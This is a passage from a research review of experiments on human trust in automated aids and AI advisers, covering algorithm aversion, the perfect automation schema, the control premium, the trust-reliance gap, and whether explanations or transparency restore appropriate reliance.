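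At the end, participants rated their trust from 1 to 5. The average was 3.03 in the high-severity groups and 3.27 in the low-severity groups. Trust was lowest when a severe error came last, at 2.72, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. One participant counted the errors correctly but gave more weight to the kind of mistake, commenting, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

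The combined effect of lateness and severity is less certain than the figure of 2.72 makes it look. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no error, severity and timing each still mattered, but only just, and the evidence that they reinforced one another became weak (*p* = .08). The significant differences between particular groups all came from the military setting, where a severe final error lowered trust by 0.85 compared with no error. The corresponding drop in the social media setting was 0.55, which could have been chance. The two drops are not far apart and the setting had no significant effect overall, so these results don't show that people forgive errors in social media moderation but not in military systems.

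Participants also gave their ratings straight after the last image, so a final error was still fresh and the system had no chance to make up for it. Some who saw a mistake on the first image said they changed their minds as the system classified more images correctly. In one earlier robot experiment, a failure at the end of a task reduced trust the most, but in another, Rossi and colleagues found that severe errors reduced trust more when they came at the beginning.

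Timing could matter in the soldier-detection experiments because students chose how to be rewarded after the last slide. A student who had just seen the aid miss an easy soldier on slide 198 might choose differently from one who had seen the same error on slide 5. Severity probably matters less in these experiments, since the instructions described misses and false alarms as equally serious and each photograph had no more than a few cents at stake. Freel and colleagues measured trust but did not have participants decide whether to rely on the classifier.

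### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

Inflated self-confidence, easy errors and unequal updating could apply equally to a human adviser. The perfect automation schema, which Dzindolet and colleagues suggested to explain the greater disuse of the program, is specific to machines. People supposedly expect more of a machine and then judge it more harshly for the same mistake.

High expectations alone would produce a little of this effect. If a student treats each slide purely as evidence, her estimate of an aid's accuracy drops after a failure in proportion to the accuracy she expected. If she expected 93% from the program and 77% from a person, and was equally sure of both figures, her estimate would fall about a fifth more after the program's first failure than after the person's. But she would still end up ranking the two by their records. To explain why students turn down the better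 aid, the schema has to include something stronger, such as a belief that a machine must be broken if it makes an error that would be normal for a person.

The Berlin experiments tested the idea by giving participants the same recommendations but telling them that the adviser was an AI system, a conventional decision support system or an experienced colleague. In each experiment, 268 to 281 people remained after attention checks and exclusions, and they trusted the supposed colleague most.

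| Task | Average trust in the human (0–100) | In the AI system | In the decision support system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 84.7 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| Simulated X-rays | 82.6 | 65.7 | 69.6 |
| Chemical containers | 78.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 |

Seeing the adviser make an obvious mistake did not reduce trust in the machines more than in the human. The researchers also measured one form of reliance: how far each participant's decision departed from the recommendation. In the loan task, participants who saw the error departed further from the advice, but the kind of adviser made no difference. The researchers suggested that their results pointed to an "imperfect automation schema" instead.

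The preference for humans reversed when the researchers asked participants how willing they would be to be judged by such an adviser alone. On a seven-point scale for the loan task, willingness averaged 3.7 for the AI system, 3.9 for the decision support system and 2.8 for the human. The researchers think people may value a machine's consistency and lack of personal bias when they are the applicant. So people may not have a single attitude to machines that a schema could describe.

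These experiments differ somewhat from the soldier-detection studies. Participants had heard that the adviser was more than 90% reliable, so one mistake in ten trials hardly contradicted their expectations and would have caused little of the disappointment that the theory depends on. The whole session took about ten minutes. The human adviser was also an experienced colleague, while the human aid in the 2002 experiments was the previous participant.

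The last of these differences is important. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023), in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, ran another simulated X-ray task in which the adviser was an AI system, a human expert or a human novice. The adviser performed perfectly at first, then made errors, then became perfect again. Participants trusted the expert most, the AI system next and the novice least. This ranking largely reconciles the conflicting results on expectations. The Cameron students expected more of a purpose-built program than of a novice, whereas people who compare a machine with an expert expect more of the expert.

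Rieger and colleagues' results do not support the claim that people judge machines more harshly than humans for their mistakes. Both trust and behaviour were measured, and both fell after the adviser made errors and recovered when the errors stopped. Forgiveness did not differ between the AI system, the expert and the novice. The comparison with the novice is the closest to the one in the original research, and if the original explanation were right, the AI system should have lost more trust than the novice.

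*Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, a master's thesis (Guo, 2026), reports the opposite of what the schema predicts. In a small laboratory experiment at Delft University of Technology, 40 people assembled figures from blocks while a teammate, either a human working with the experimenter or a robot with a humanlike face, gave spoken instructions. In the second round, the teammate left out a block and afterwards took the blame. Guo estimates that overall trust, measured by questionnaire, fell by 1.29 points after the human's mistake and by 0.34 after the robot's.

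However, belief in the teammate's competence, the component of that score closest to trust in a contrast detector, fell by nearly the same amount for the human (1.98) and the robot (1.80). Participants became more convinced that the robot cared about them after the round in which it erred, perhaps because it had just accepted responsibility, and this kept its overall score from falling further. Their stated willingness to depend on the teammate fell much more for the human, but it had started much higher and ended at about the same level as for the robot. With 20 people in each group, recruited through friends and acquaintances, the thesis is weak evidence that people are harder on humans, but it gives some reason to doubt that a machine's mistake always reduces trust more than a human's. Guo did not measure reliance.

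Experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey support the original claim. In 2015 they introduced the term *algorithm aversion* for people's tendency to abandon a forecasting algorithm after seeing it err, even when it does better than a human forecaster. Participants lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human after similar mistakes. Han and Ko found that participants at first preferred algorithmic financial advisers to human ones, and that a single error then substantially reduced trust in the AI adviser. But the experiment that introduced errors varied the AI's accuracy and its explanations, and the comparison between human and algorithmic advisers came from a separate experiment with 189 people. The results therefore show that an error hurts trust in an AI adviser, but not that it hurts more than a human adviser's error would.

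*Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a summary of two academic experiments by the consultancy OwnYourAI, directly compares the effects of AI and human errors. Participants estimated weights, an objective task, or scored attractiveness, a subjective one, with advice from an AI system or a human expert. The adviser gave accurate estimates, then made a large error, and in most conditions apologised for it. The experiments measured reliance by how far participants moved their estimates towards the advice, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it completely. Reliance fell by 0.45 after an AI's error and apology and by 0.34 after a human expert's.

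This is the best recent support for the idea that people forgive machines less, but it concerns behaviour. Participants' confidence in the advice, which is closer to trust, did not fall significantly more for the AI. If this pattern is real, questionnaires could understate how much more harshly people treat machines after a mistake. That would not account for all the contrary evidence, because the Berlin researchers also recorded behaviour. Part of the gap between 0.45 and 0.34 may also reflect how people feel about a machine that apologises. An apology from a program may seem hollow or odd, and according to OwnYourAI, a simple one did not restore reliance and could even do harm.

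Reviews of the wider literature now draw more cautious conclusions. *The guarded engagement loop* (June 2026) describes reactions to algorithmic errors as more variable than the early studies implied. The likely reasons it lists include the type of task, the user's expertise and how easily the user can check an answer. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* (October 2026) concludes that resistance to AI advice is "neither universal nor stable".

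The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. In the apology experiments, reliance on the AI fell further on the objective task than on the subjective one, which makes sense if people are less forgiving when a machine fails at something they think machines should do well. Looking for a soldier in a photograph is an objective task, so the greater disuse of the program in 2002 fits this pattern. But reading X-rays and judging chemical containers are objective tasks too, and the Berlin participants were no less forgiving of the machines in those tasks. The perfect automation schema therefore has weaker support than the obvious-error explanation, which requires no special belief about machines and is supported by a direct experimental test.

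## Is refusing a better aid always a matter of distrust?

A student may refuse an aid she knows is better because she wants to be paid for her own work. The reasons students wrote down suggest that this was fairly common.

### The reasons students gave

Dzindolet and colleagues report that in one of the experiments published in 2002, 23% of students wrote that they trusted the automated aid less than they trusted themselves. This may undercount distrust, because a student who wrote about fairness could also have doubted the aid. Still, most students did not mention distrust.

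Some students had learned that the aid made about as many errors as they did. Of these, 71% explained that relying on it would not earn them any more. They were right, so their choice was not disuse. Their preference for their own judgment still needs explaining, because people with nothing to gain either way would be expected to split about evenly.

Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that relying on their own answers gave students an *illusion of control*, the psychologist Ellen Langer's term for people's tendency to act as if they could influence outcomes that they can't. The paid trials apparently came from slides the students had already answered, so they had nothing left to control when they chose. Another possible explanation is that students who saw no difference between the two options had to pick one and chose their own answers by default.

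Other students felt that they ought to rely on themselves. One wrote that basing the coupons on their own performance "seems more 'fair' to me". Dzindolet and colleagues call this a *moral obligation* to rely on oneself. Of the students with a human aid, 24 (43.64%) gave such a reason, compared with 9 (16.67%) of those with the automated aid. Perhaps collecting coupons for a fellow student's work feels like taking credit for it, a concern that doesn't arise with a contrast detector.

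This difference does not explain why students disused the program more than the person. If obligation were the main reason for refusing an aid, we would expect them to have refused the human one more often. Obligation may explain some refusals of the program, but five out of six students who worked with the program did not mention it.

These percentages can't be added up into a breakdown of motives, because they describe different groups of students. The students also wrote their reasons after choosing, and may have found it easier to give a respectable reason than the real one. For example, a student might prefer to write "It seems fairer" rather than "I think I'm better than the machine", especially if she had just learned that she wasn't better.

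### Misjudging the better option or disregarding it

Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, describe three ways people end up with the worse option. They may not recognise that they can choose between automation and doing the task themselves. They may misjudge how good either option is, which is an *appraisal error*. Or they may know which option is better and choose the other anyway, which the researchers called an "action error" in 2002 and later renamed an *intent error*.

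Students in the soldier-detection task can hardly fail to recognise that they have a choice, because the researchers spell out both options. The other two errors can look identical. Suppose two students each made 40 errors and their aids each made 20. One believes she made only 15, so she keeps her own answers. The other accepts both totals but wants to earn the coupons herself. Both have refused a better aid, but accurate information would help only the one who misjudged her own performance.

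The same three researchers tried to reduce both kinds of error in *Automation Usage Decisions* (2007), again using a target-detection task. Participants received feedback on their own and the machine's performance, which should correct a mistaken appraisal. Scenario training was meant for people who had this information and disregarded it. With feedback alone, 55% of participants still did not rely on the better aid, compared with 29% of those who received both feedback and scenario training.

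The training removed nearly half of the refusals that remained after feedback, lowering the rate from 55% to 29%. If trust alone drove reliance, training that told people nothing further about the aid's accuracy should have made no difference once feedback had shown them that the aid was more accurate. The drop suggests that many participants had been refusing for some other reason, and that it was fairly easy to persuade them to stop.

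However, this reading assumes that the feedback corrected people's beliefs. A participant can read that she made twice as many errors as the aid and blame bad luck. If the training persuaded her to take the totals seriously, it fixed an appraisal error after all. Asking participants, just before they chose, how many errors they expected from themselves and from the aid would help distinguish the two kinds of error. The 29% who still refused the aid could also have been making either kind.

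In a 2009 experiment on competition between people and machines, Beck, McKinney and colleagues told all participants how many errors each side had made. Some participants then chose between their own performance and the automation's, while others chose between another person's performance and the automation's. People whose own performance was an option disused the automation more, rejecting it when it was better. They also misused it less, because preferring oneself is the correct choice when the machine is worse. The researchers call this unwillingness to use automation a "John Henry effect", after the railway worker of American folklore who died beating a steam drill in a race.

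This is better evidence for intent errors than the written reasons are, because it doesn't depend on people knowing or admitting why they chose as they did. But it doesn't rule out self-flattery, since people may discount an unflattering error count more readily when it is their own.

### What a refusal costs

Over the ten paid trials, choosing the aid changes a student's expected payment by $5.00 × (*a* − *h*), where *a* is the aid's accuracy and *h* is hers. In the earlier example, where she is right 80% of the time and the aid 90%, relying on herself lowers her expected payment from $4.50 to $4.00.

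If a student's errors and the aid's are independent, refusing an aid with half her error rate would lose her nothing in more than a third of cases. She would earn more from the aid's answers in about 62% of random draws of ten trials, the same from either in 21%, and more from her own in the remaining 16% or so.

Now suppose that she places a value of *c* dollars on having the reward depend on her own work. She will choose the aid only if

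$5.00 × (*a*′ − *h*′) > *c*,

where *a*′ and *h*′ are the accuracies that she believes the aid and she have. A low *a*′ is distrust of the aid, and an inflated *h*′ is overconfidence. Fairness, pride and a wish for control all raise *c*. When the two accuracies seem about equal, even a tiny *c* settles the matter, which may be what happened with the 71%. A single refusal shows only that the inequality failed. If *c* is 60 cents, a student with perfectly accurate beliefs will refuse the aid in the example, and by her own lights she is making no mistake.

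A similar measurement by economists suggests that 60 cents is a plausible value. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, had people bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and separately recorded how likely participants thought each was to succeed. Given those beliefs, people who cared only about money would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions, but participants did so in 64.9%. The average participant was willing to give up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to keep control. The student who gives up 50 cents out of $4.50 sacrifices about 11%, which is in the same range.

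The comparison is limited because the partner in the quiz was a person, so some of the reluctance may have been about depending on a stranger. It also doesn't show how many students would refuse. Control raised the share of bets that quiz participants placed on themselves by only 8.5 percentage points, but many of those decisions may not have been close, while the student in the example is near the point where the average participant would be undecided.

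Overconfidence and the wish for control often occur together. In a 2012 working-paper version of *The Control Premium*, participants were 20% more likely to choose to control their own payoff than people with accurate beliefs who aimed only to maximise their earnings. Overconfidence explained some of the difference, but only a preference for control could explain 34% of it. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, likewise found that people paid too much to keep control over their payoffs, for both gains and losses, after allowing for how good they thought they were.

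People may also refuse an aid out of pride. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters Controlling for Control* points out that people may enjoy making positive statements about themselves, or make them to get favourable treatment from others. Choosing one's own answers over the aid's in front of a psychologist is a kind of positive statement about oneself. An experimenter who treats the choice as a measure of belief alone will therefore tend to overestimate how highly people rate themselves or, in the soldier-detection task, how poorly they rate the aid.

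Dzindolet and colleagues would not see any of this as an objection to their account, because their 2001 framework treats feelings of control, moral obligation and relative trust as separate influences on whether people use automation. That is a fair reply to anyone who reads them as saying that refusal always means distrust. But the framework doesn't specify how much weight each influence has, and a model with three possible reasons for refusing an aid can explain almost any refusal after the fact. To test it properly, researchers would need to measure each influence before people choose whether to use the aid.

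Changing the payment would be a simple way to test whether distrust explains a refusal. If *c* is a fixed amount, it should matter less as the stakes rise. At $5.00 per correct answer, refusing the aid in the example would cost $5.00 on average, and a student who only wanted to earn their own snacks would probably accept the aid. A student who believes that the aid is worse would have even more reason to refuse it. The test would be less clear if people demand more for giving up control when more is at stake, which the percentages in the quiz experiment do not rule out.

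Cornelius (2015), in *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions*, a thesis supervised by Beck, varied the stakes. Participants made simulated firing decisions with or without advice from a machine that never erred, and could earn 0, 3 or 6 credit points. The number of points had no significant effect in any of the analyses, but this is weak evidence that stakes don't matter, because three or six points may be too few to affect decisions. People who had the machine made fewer errors and decided faster when they were right. When they were wrong, they took longer than people without it, perhaps because they hesitated before going against the advice.

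The framework makes two predictions about stakes that seem to conflict. When success matters a great deal, people should work harder and rely less on automation, so disuse may be a bigger problem in combat than misuse. Yet Dzindolet and colleagues also predict that larger rewards or penalties would have reduced disuse in the reward experiments. Both could be true, because a student who has finished the slides can't improve her answers by trying harder, while a gunner still has a reason to look again for himself.

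### How well do trust ratings predict use?

If distrust is only one reason for refusing an aid, people's trust ratings should only imperfectly predict whether they use it. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it. The average correlation across people was quite low, so those who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence.

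A low correlation between trust in an aid and use of it can be consistent with trust-based theories. Suppose people decide purely by comparing their trust in the aid with their trust in themselves, and that the two vary independently and by the same amount. Trust in the aid alone would then correlate with the difference between them at 1/√2, or about 0.71. Measurement error would lower this further. If the trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and the measure of use has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation would be about 0.71 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or 0.45, even though relative trust fully determined people's decisions.

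Correlations near zero are harder to explain in this way, and a recent Army study found no detectable relationship between trust and reliance. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 Army aviators handle four tasks at once on a simulator, with automation available for each. The aviators rated their general trust in automation beforehand and their trust in this particular automation after each of four trials. Neither set of ratings predicted how long they left the automation on, and neither did whether the automation was 70% or 90% reliable.

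The kind of task mattered much more. Across 68 trials, the aviators handed over resource management in 59 and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept an on-screen prompt to use the automation when their workload was high. They generally scored better when they used it. Ranes and colleagues describe a "belief-behavior gap", although a study of 17 people could easily miss a moderate relationship between trust and use. The aviators were also much busier than a student looking at one photograph at a time, and a busy person may turn on automation she doubts because she can't do every task herself.

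Even a clear positive correlation can mislead. *Show me the evidence* (2026) studied people checking facts with an AI system and found a correlation of 0.425 between trust and agreement with the AI's advice across all participants. But the correlation was negative in each of the three groups, which received different kinds of explanation or none, and significantly so in two. The overall correlation must therefore come from differences between the groups. Groups with higher trust also followed the AI more, while the more trusting people within a group tended to follow it less, if anything.

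One possible reason is that agreement is a poor measure of reliance. One participant reported checking the AI's claims because they distrusted it. If the evidence supported those claims, such a person would agree with the AI without having relied on it. The aid-first version of the soldier task has the same weakness, but the reward choice avoids it.

Liking may also matter. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave people an X-ray screening task in which an automated aid and what they believed was another person advised them simultaneously. Participants heavily underused both advisers. Among those who did take advice, people who liked the automation more than the human came to rely on it relatively more during the first half of the task. Later in the task, neither relative liking nor relative trust was significantly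 related to reliance.

People can also rely heavily on a source they say they distrust. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students were openly sceptical of AI systems, citing made-up answers and weak mathematics, but relied on them heavily. They used human experts less despite trusting them more, partly because of social barriers to asking a person for help, so their lower use of experts was not a sign of distrust.

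In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when people discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant. Participants whose assistant had argued for the wrong answer every time rated it at about 2.5 out of 7, yet still followed it on 61% of final questions, which were the ones they had felt least sure about. In a later experiment, the final question was one that participants had answered correctly and with high confidence, and those who had received feedback on a consistently wrong assistant followed it only 21% of the time. The experiments differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that people may follow advice they think poorly of when they have even less faith in their own answer. In the soldier-detection experiments, most students apparently thought well of their own answers, so the same comparison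 would make them more likely to refuse an aid they thought was quite good.

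## Does explaining why the aid errs restore reliance?

Explaining why an aid errs doesn't hide its answers or change its error rate, so it can affect reliance only by changing how people interpret the errors. This makes it a more practical remedy than hiding the answers. In the third of the 2003 studies by Dzindolet and colleagues, students relied more on the aid when they knew why it might err, whether the aid was good or bad.

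### The third study

Participants did the usual soldier-detection task, but this time the researchers explained why the aid might err. They apparently described the aid's weaknesses in general rather than explaining each mistake as it happened. For a contrast detector, the explanation might be that a tree's shadow can be shaped like a person.

Students who knew why the aid might err trusted it and relied on it more than those who had no explanation. The earlier experiments had mostly failed to achieve this for students with a superior aid. But students with an inferior aid relied on it as much as the others relied on a superior one. Dzindolet and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation raised trust and reliance "even when the trust was unwarranted".

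The explanation therefore reduced disuse but increased misuse. If it had helped students judge the aid, they would have relied more on superior aids and still relied little on inferior ones. An experiment with students can easily miss a small difference between two groups, so finding none doesn't prove that they behaved identically. But the difference should have been large if students could tell a good aid from a bad one.

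A simple warning probably would not have had the same effect, because students in other experiments in the series knew in advance that the aid was imperfect and still lost faith in it. They seem to have needed a reason for the errors. But an explanation also suggests that the designers understand their program, and it may sound like an endorsement when it comes from the experimenter. To separate these effects, researchers could give some students an explanation with no real content, such as "the program sometimes errs because of the way it processes images".

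### How an explanation excuses errors

Suppose a student sees the program answer "present" for a slide of an empty hillside. Without an explanation, she doesn't know what went wrong. The same fault could affect any slide, even one that looks nothing like this one, so she has reason to doubt all of the program's answers and may conclude that it is broken.

Suppose a participant already knows that shadows can fool the program, and when it makes a mistake, she notices a dark shape under a tree. She can see a cause for the mistake and has no reason to think the program will fail where there are no such shadows. She also expected mistakes like this, so this one is weaker evidence that something is wrong.

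A calculation with invented numbers shows how large this effect could be. Before the first slide, the student thinks there is a 90% chance that the program works as designed and a 10% chance that it is broken. She assumes that a broken program would err on 40% of slides. Without an explanation, she expects a working program to err on only 2%. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, a single error lowers her confidence that the program works to

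(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.40) ≈ 31%.

If the explanation leads her to expect a working program to err on 20% of slides, the same error lowers her confidence only to

(0.9 × 0.20) / (0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.40) ≈ 82%.

However, the 20% is her own guess, because she was told why the program errs but not how often. She could just as well have guessed 10% or 40%. If she guesses 40%, she will expect a working program to err as often as a broken one, so errors won't lower her confidence, however many she sees.

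She is also asking whether the program is faulty, when she should be asking whether it detects soldiers better than she does. A program can work exactly as designed and still do worse than she does. The explanation addresses her worry about a fault, but it doesn't compare the program's performance with hers.

The same explanation can be true of a good aid and a bad one. Suppose 80 of the 200 slides contain confusing shadows, and two programs err only on those slides, one on 20 of them and the other on 60. "Shadows can fool the program" is true of both, but a student who makes 40 errors on her own should rely only on the first. To work out an aid's error rate from this explanation, she would have to know how often the confusing condition occurs and how often the aid fails when it does.

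Knowing the cause could still be very useful if she were free to decide on each slide whether to rely on the program. She could follow either program on the 120 slides without confusing shadows, where neither errs, and use her own judgment on the other 80. If she errs on 20% of those, she will make 16 errors, fewer than she or either program would make alone, so even the inferior aid would be worth having.

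The all-or-nothing reward choice doesn't allow this. The aid-first procedure does, but only if she notices the shadow before the photograph disappears. The example also assumes that she knows every cause of error. If the program sometimes fails for other reasons, she will follow it on slides where she wrongly believes it is safe.

### Explanations after a mistake

It is harder for an explanation to influence people after an error, because they have already formed an opinion of the aid. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, measured how far opinions recover. One of the four authors works at the Army Research Laboratory, which also took part in the original soldier-detection research.

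In the experiment, 44 students, most of them Dutch, played a video game that resembled a first-person shooter, scouting a forest and a deserted village for enemy troops. They were told to stay as close as possible to a partner who led the way and could detect explosives. Half of the students had a human soldier as their partner, and the rest had a four-legged robot. In fact, an experimenter in the next room controlled both.

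In each mission, the partner first guided the student safely past an explosive. After its second instruction, an explosive went off a few metres ahead, startling the student but doing no harm. In one mission, the partner then said it had given bad advice and added, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Every student heard both explanations, in varying order.

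The students rated the partner's ability, benevolence (whether it would act in their interest) and integrity from 1 to 5, before the explosion, just after it, and again after the explanation.

| Rating and explanation | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, weak sensor | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability, quickest route | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence, weak sensor | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
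| Benevolence, quickest route | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity, weak sensor | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity, quickest route | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After the partner blamed its sensor, all three ratings recovered, and benevolence and integrity returned almost to their starting points. After it said it had put speed first, students rated its benevolence even lower. Each explanation was as effective from the human partner as from the robot.

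The ability rating, which is the closest to trust in a contrast detector, regained only about a third of what it had lost. Even that much recovery is surprising, because a sensor that was too weak for one explosive will probably be too weak for the next, and the partner never said that anyone had fixed it. Kox and colleagues had expected the admission to make it harder to rebuild confidence in the partner's ability.

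They suggest two reasons why it didn't. The partner admitted responsibility, so the explanation may have worked partly as an apology. Some students also seem to have separated the partner from its equipment, writing that it decided based on what its sensors detected. Like the student who blames the shadow and not the program, these students blame one part of the system and think better of the rest, although their safety depends on the whole system.

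But the experiment doesn't establish that either explanation improved ratings of ability, because no group saw the explosion without hearing an explanation. Ratings of ability recovered by a similar amount after both explanations, which we would expect if students had simply calmed down as the mission went on. The results for benevolence are more convincing, because the two explanations moved those ratings in opposite directions, which the passage of time can't account for. The ability result is the relevant one for a contrast detector, since nobody suspects it of bad intentions.

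Trust can recover without any obvious attempt to repair it. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), people's ratings of an assistive bathing robot's reliability, technical competence and understandability fell when it first made errors, then returned almost to their starting level while the errors continued. The researchers could not say why, but they raise the possibility that people saw these errors as less severe than those of a feeding robot in the same project.

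Kox and colleagues measured perceived trustworthiness and could not have learned much about reliance, because the students had orders to follow the partner. The closest measure of reliance was a question about whether the students would take the same partner on their next mission. The robot's average score was 3.2 after the explanation that its sensor was at fault and 2.5 after the speed explanation, but neither the explanation nor the type of partner had a significant effect on the answers.

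Explanations may also become less effective when errors keep happening. In a 2022 review, Esterwood and Robert listed four common ways to repair trust (apologies, denials, explanations and promises) and described each as generally effective. They tested all four against repeated mistakes in *Three Strikes and you are out!* (2023). According to Innovation Toronto, 240 people worked with a robot that made mistakes. The University of Michigan, where the researchers worked, reports that none of the strategies fully restored the robot's trustworthiness after three mistakes and three repair attempts.

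An explanation can still help without fully restoring trust, so this result isn't necessarily bad news for an aid that makes 20 errors in a session. Full restoration would also be a strange goal, because after three mistakes people have good evidence that the robot is less reliable than they had thought. An explanation that returned their trust to its original level would have made them ignore that evidence.

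The problem is more serious when the robot later improves. In Wadley's account of the study for the university, Esterwood points out that people may never give a robot that has learned from its mistakes the chance to do better. The students who refused a contrast detector had a similar problem, except that their aid had been better than they were from the start.

Unlike these repairs, the soldier-detection explanation covered a whole class of errors. A student who knows about shadows can use them to excuse the third false alarm as well as the first. A robot that explains each mistake after making it has to convince people every time, and they may reasonably wonder why it hasn't corrected a problem it can explain. This could be why a general explanation worked better in Study 3 than repeated repairs did in Michigan, but the tasks and measures differed too much to show that timing was responsible.

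### Showing how the aid works

Designers can show people how an aid reaches its answers instead of naming a cause of error. Researchers call this *transparency*, and it may let people see for themselves when an answer is wrong.

In *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality*, Oduor (2006) had people manage a simulated city, adding hospitals, housing and businesses to make its population as healthy as possible. An aid with either high or low reliability suggested what to do. Some participants saw its algorithm, the step-by-step procedure behind its suggestions, as text or as a diagram. Displaying the algorithm affected both how much people said they trusted the aid and how well they did. Both formats affected trust, so the content seems to have mattered more than the presentation.

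Trust also depended on how reliable participants thought the aid was, so they did not judge it by its explanation alone, although the equal reliance on good and bad aids in Study 3 might suggest that people do. These participants could also examine a suggestion before carrying it out, while students in the soldier-detection task have less than a second to look for the soldier themselves.

*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), a master's thesis at Colorado State University, measured trust, reliance and accuracy separately. In each trial, students saw a forecast of the next day's snowfall and decided whether to close a school, which they were supposed to do for six inches or more. Following the forecast was right 70% of the time for some students and 90% for others. Everyone completed ten trials with the forecast alone and ten in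 which they also saw the raw data behind it. Icons showed temperature, humidity and air pressure, and a map showed whether the storm was heading for the school.

The two experiments differed in why the forecasts failed. In the first, with 202 students in the analysis, the weather was hard to predict. The raw data always agreed with the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong, so students could not use the data to catch errors. In the second, with 161 students, the forecasting algorithm miscalculated. The raw data matched the snow that actually fell, so a student who understood the icons could see that the forecast was wrong before deciding. The instructions were otherwise the same, so students could learn that the algorithm was faulty only by noticing the mismatch.

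| Effect of showing the raw data | Unpredictable weather | Faulty algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Trust during the trials | Rose | Rose |
| Trust at the end of the ten trials | No significant change | Rose |
| Reliance on the forecast | No significant change | Fell |
| Accuracy of decisions | Fell | No significant change |

In the first experiment, the raw data made people trust individual forecasts more without giving them any new reason to. They did not rely on the forecasts more, and their decisions got worse. In the second experiment, people trusted the forecasts more but followed them less. Short suggests that students may have trusted the raw data and been more sceptical of the accompanying forecast, which would be a sensible response to a faulty algorithm. A single trust rating can't distinguish trust in the data from trust in the forecast.

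Relying less on the forecasts would have helped if students had rejected the incorrect ones. In the second experiment, a student who understood the data perfectly would have followed the 70% reliable forecast in seven trials out of ten and made no mistakes. But accuracy hardly changed, so students must have rejected correct forecasts about as often as incorrect ones. Several said the icons confused them.

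Short treats reliance as well calibrated when people follow a forecast about as often as it is correct. That standard makes sense only if people can tell which forecasts are wrong. Someone who follows a 70% reliable forecast in a random 70% of trials, and does the opposite in the rest, will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Without other information, they would do better to follow the forecast every time, which would make them right 70% of the time.

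The differences between the experiments are also less certain than they appear in the table. When Short compared the two experiments directly, neither reliance (*p* = .33) nor accuracy (*p* = .07) differed significantly. The trials with raw data also used different snowfall figures from the trials without it. People were less willing to follow forecasts near the six-inch limit, so some of the apparent effect of the raw data could come from differences in the forecasts.

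About 78% of students in the first experiment and 84% in the second preferred the forecasts that included the raw data. Most also believed those forecasts were more accurate, though both kinds were equally reliable. As in Study 3, the extra information improved people's opinion of the system without improving the system itself.

Earlier research on transparency had been more encouraging. Short cites a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency on average increased trust (an effect size of 0.81) and, to a lesser extent, reliance (0.45), and substantially reduced people's errors (−0.99). Errors fell less when the automation failed (−0.44), which is when people most needed to catch a mistake, than in routine use (−1.02). But they fell in both situations, which suggests that the additional reliance was not mostly misplaced.

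In a 2024 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, which Short also describes, participants ran missions with unmanned vehicles, using advice that was right either 65% or 90% of the time. Greater transparency made them more accurate and less likely to reject good advice, but only when the advice was right 65% of the time. Transparency can therefore help people use a less reliable aid well, which merely excusing its errors would not do.

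### Trust, reliance or better decisions?

The main tests differ in when people received the explanation, what it contained and what the researchers measured.

| Test | Timing | Content | Trust | Reliance or decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dzindolet and colleagues | Apparently before the errors | A cause | Rose | Reliance rose, even on inferior aids |
| Kox and colleagues | After an error | A cause | Partly recovered | Reliance not measured |
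| Esterwood and Robert | After each error | One of four repairs | Not fully restored after three errors | Not the subject of the study |
| Oduor | During the task | The aid's algorithm | Changed | Performance changed |
| Short | Before each outcome | Raw data | Rose during the trials | Reliance steady or lower, accuracy steady or lower |

The claim that explanations raise trust has the most support. It holds for explanations of why an aid errs and of how it works, and the meta-analysis also supports it. It doesn't always hold, since raw data had no detectable effect on final trust in the first snowfall experiment. It also doesn't establish whether the additional trust is deserved.

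Explanations raised reliance in Study 3 and do so on average in transparency experiments, but in the second snowfall experiment trust rose while reliance fell. Lee and See describe trust as a guide for managing automation too complex to follow in detail. An explanation that only reassures people should strengthen their trust and leave them dependent on that trust. If the explanation lets them check individual answers, they need trust less as a guide and may well use the aid less when they see it going wrong.

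An explanation improves decisions only if people can use it to tell good answers from bad ones, or a good aid from a bad one. The explanation in Study 3 did not help students tell a good aid from a bad one, and the reward choice gives them no way to act on their judgement of individual answers. A warning about shadows might improve their decisions if they could overrule the aid on individual slides and recognise the misleading shadows before the photograph vanished.

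## Why do people over-rely when the aid answers first?

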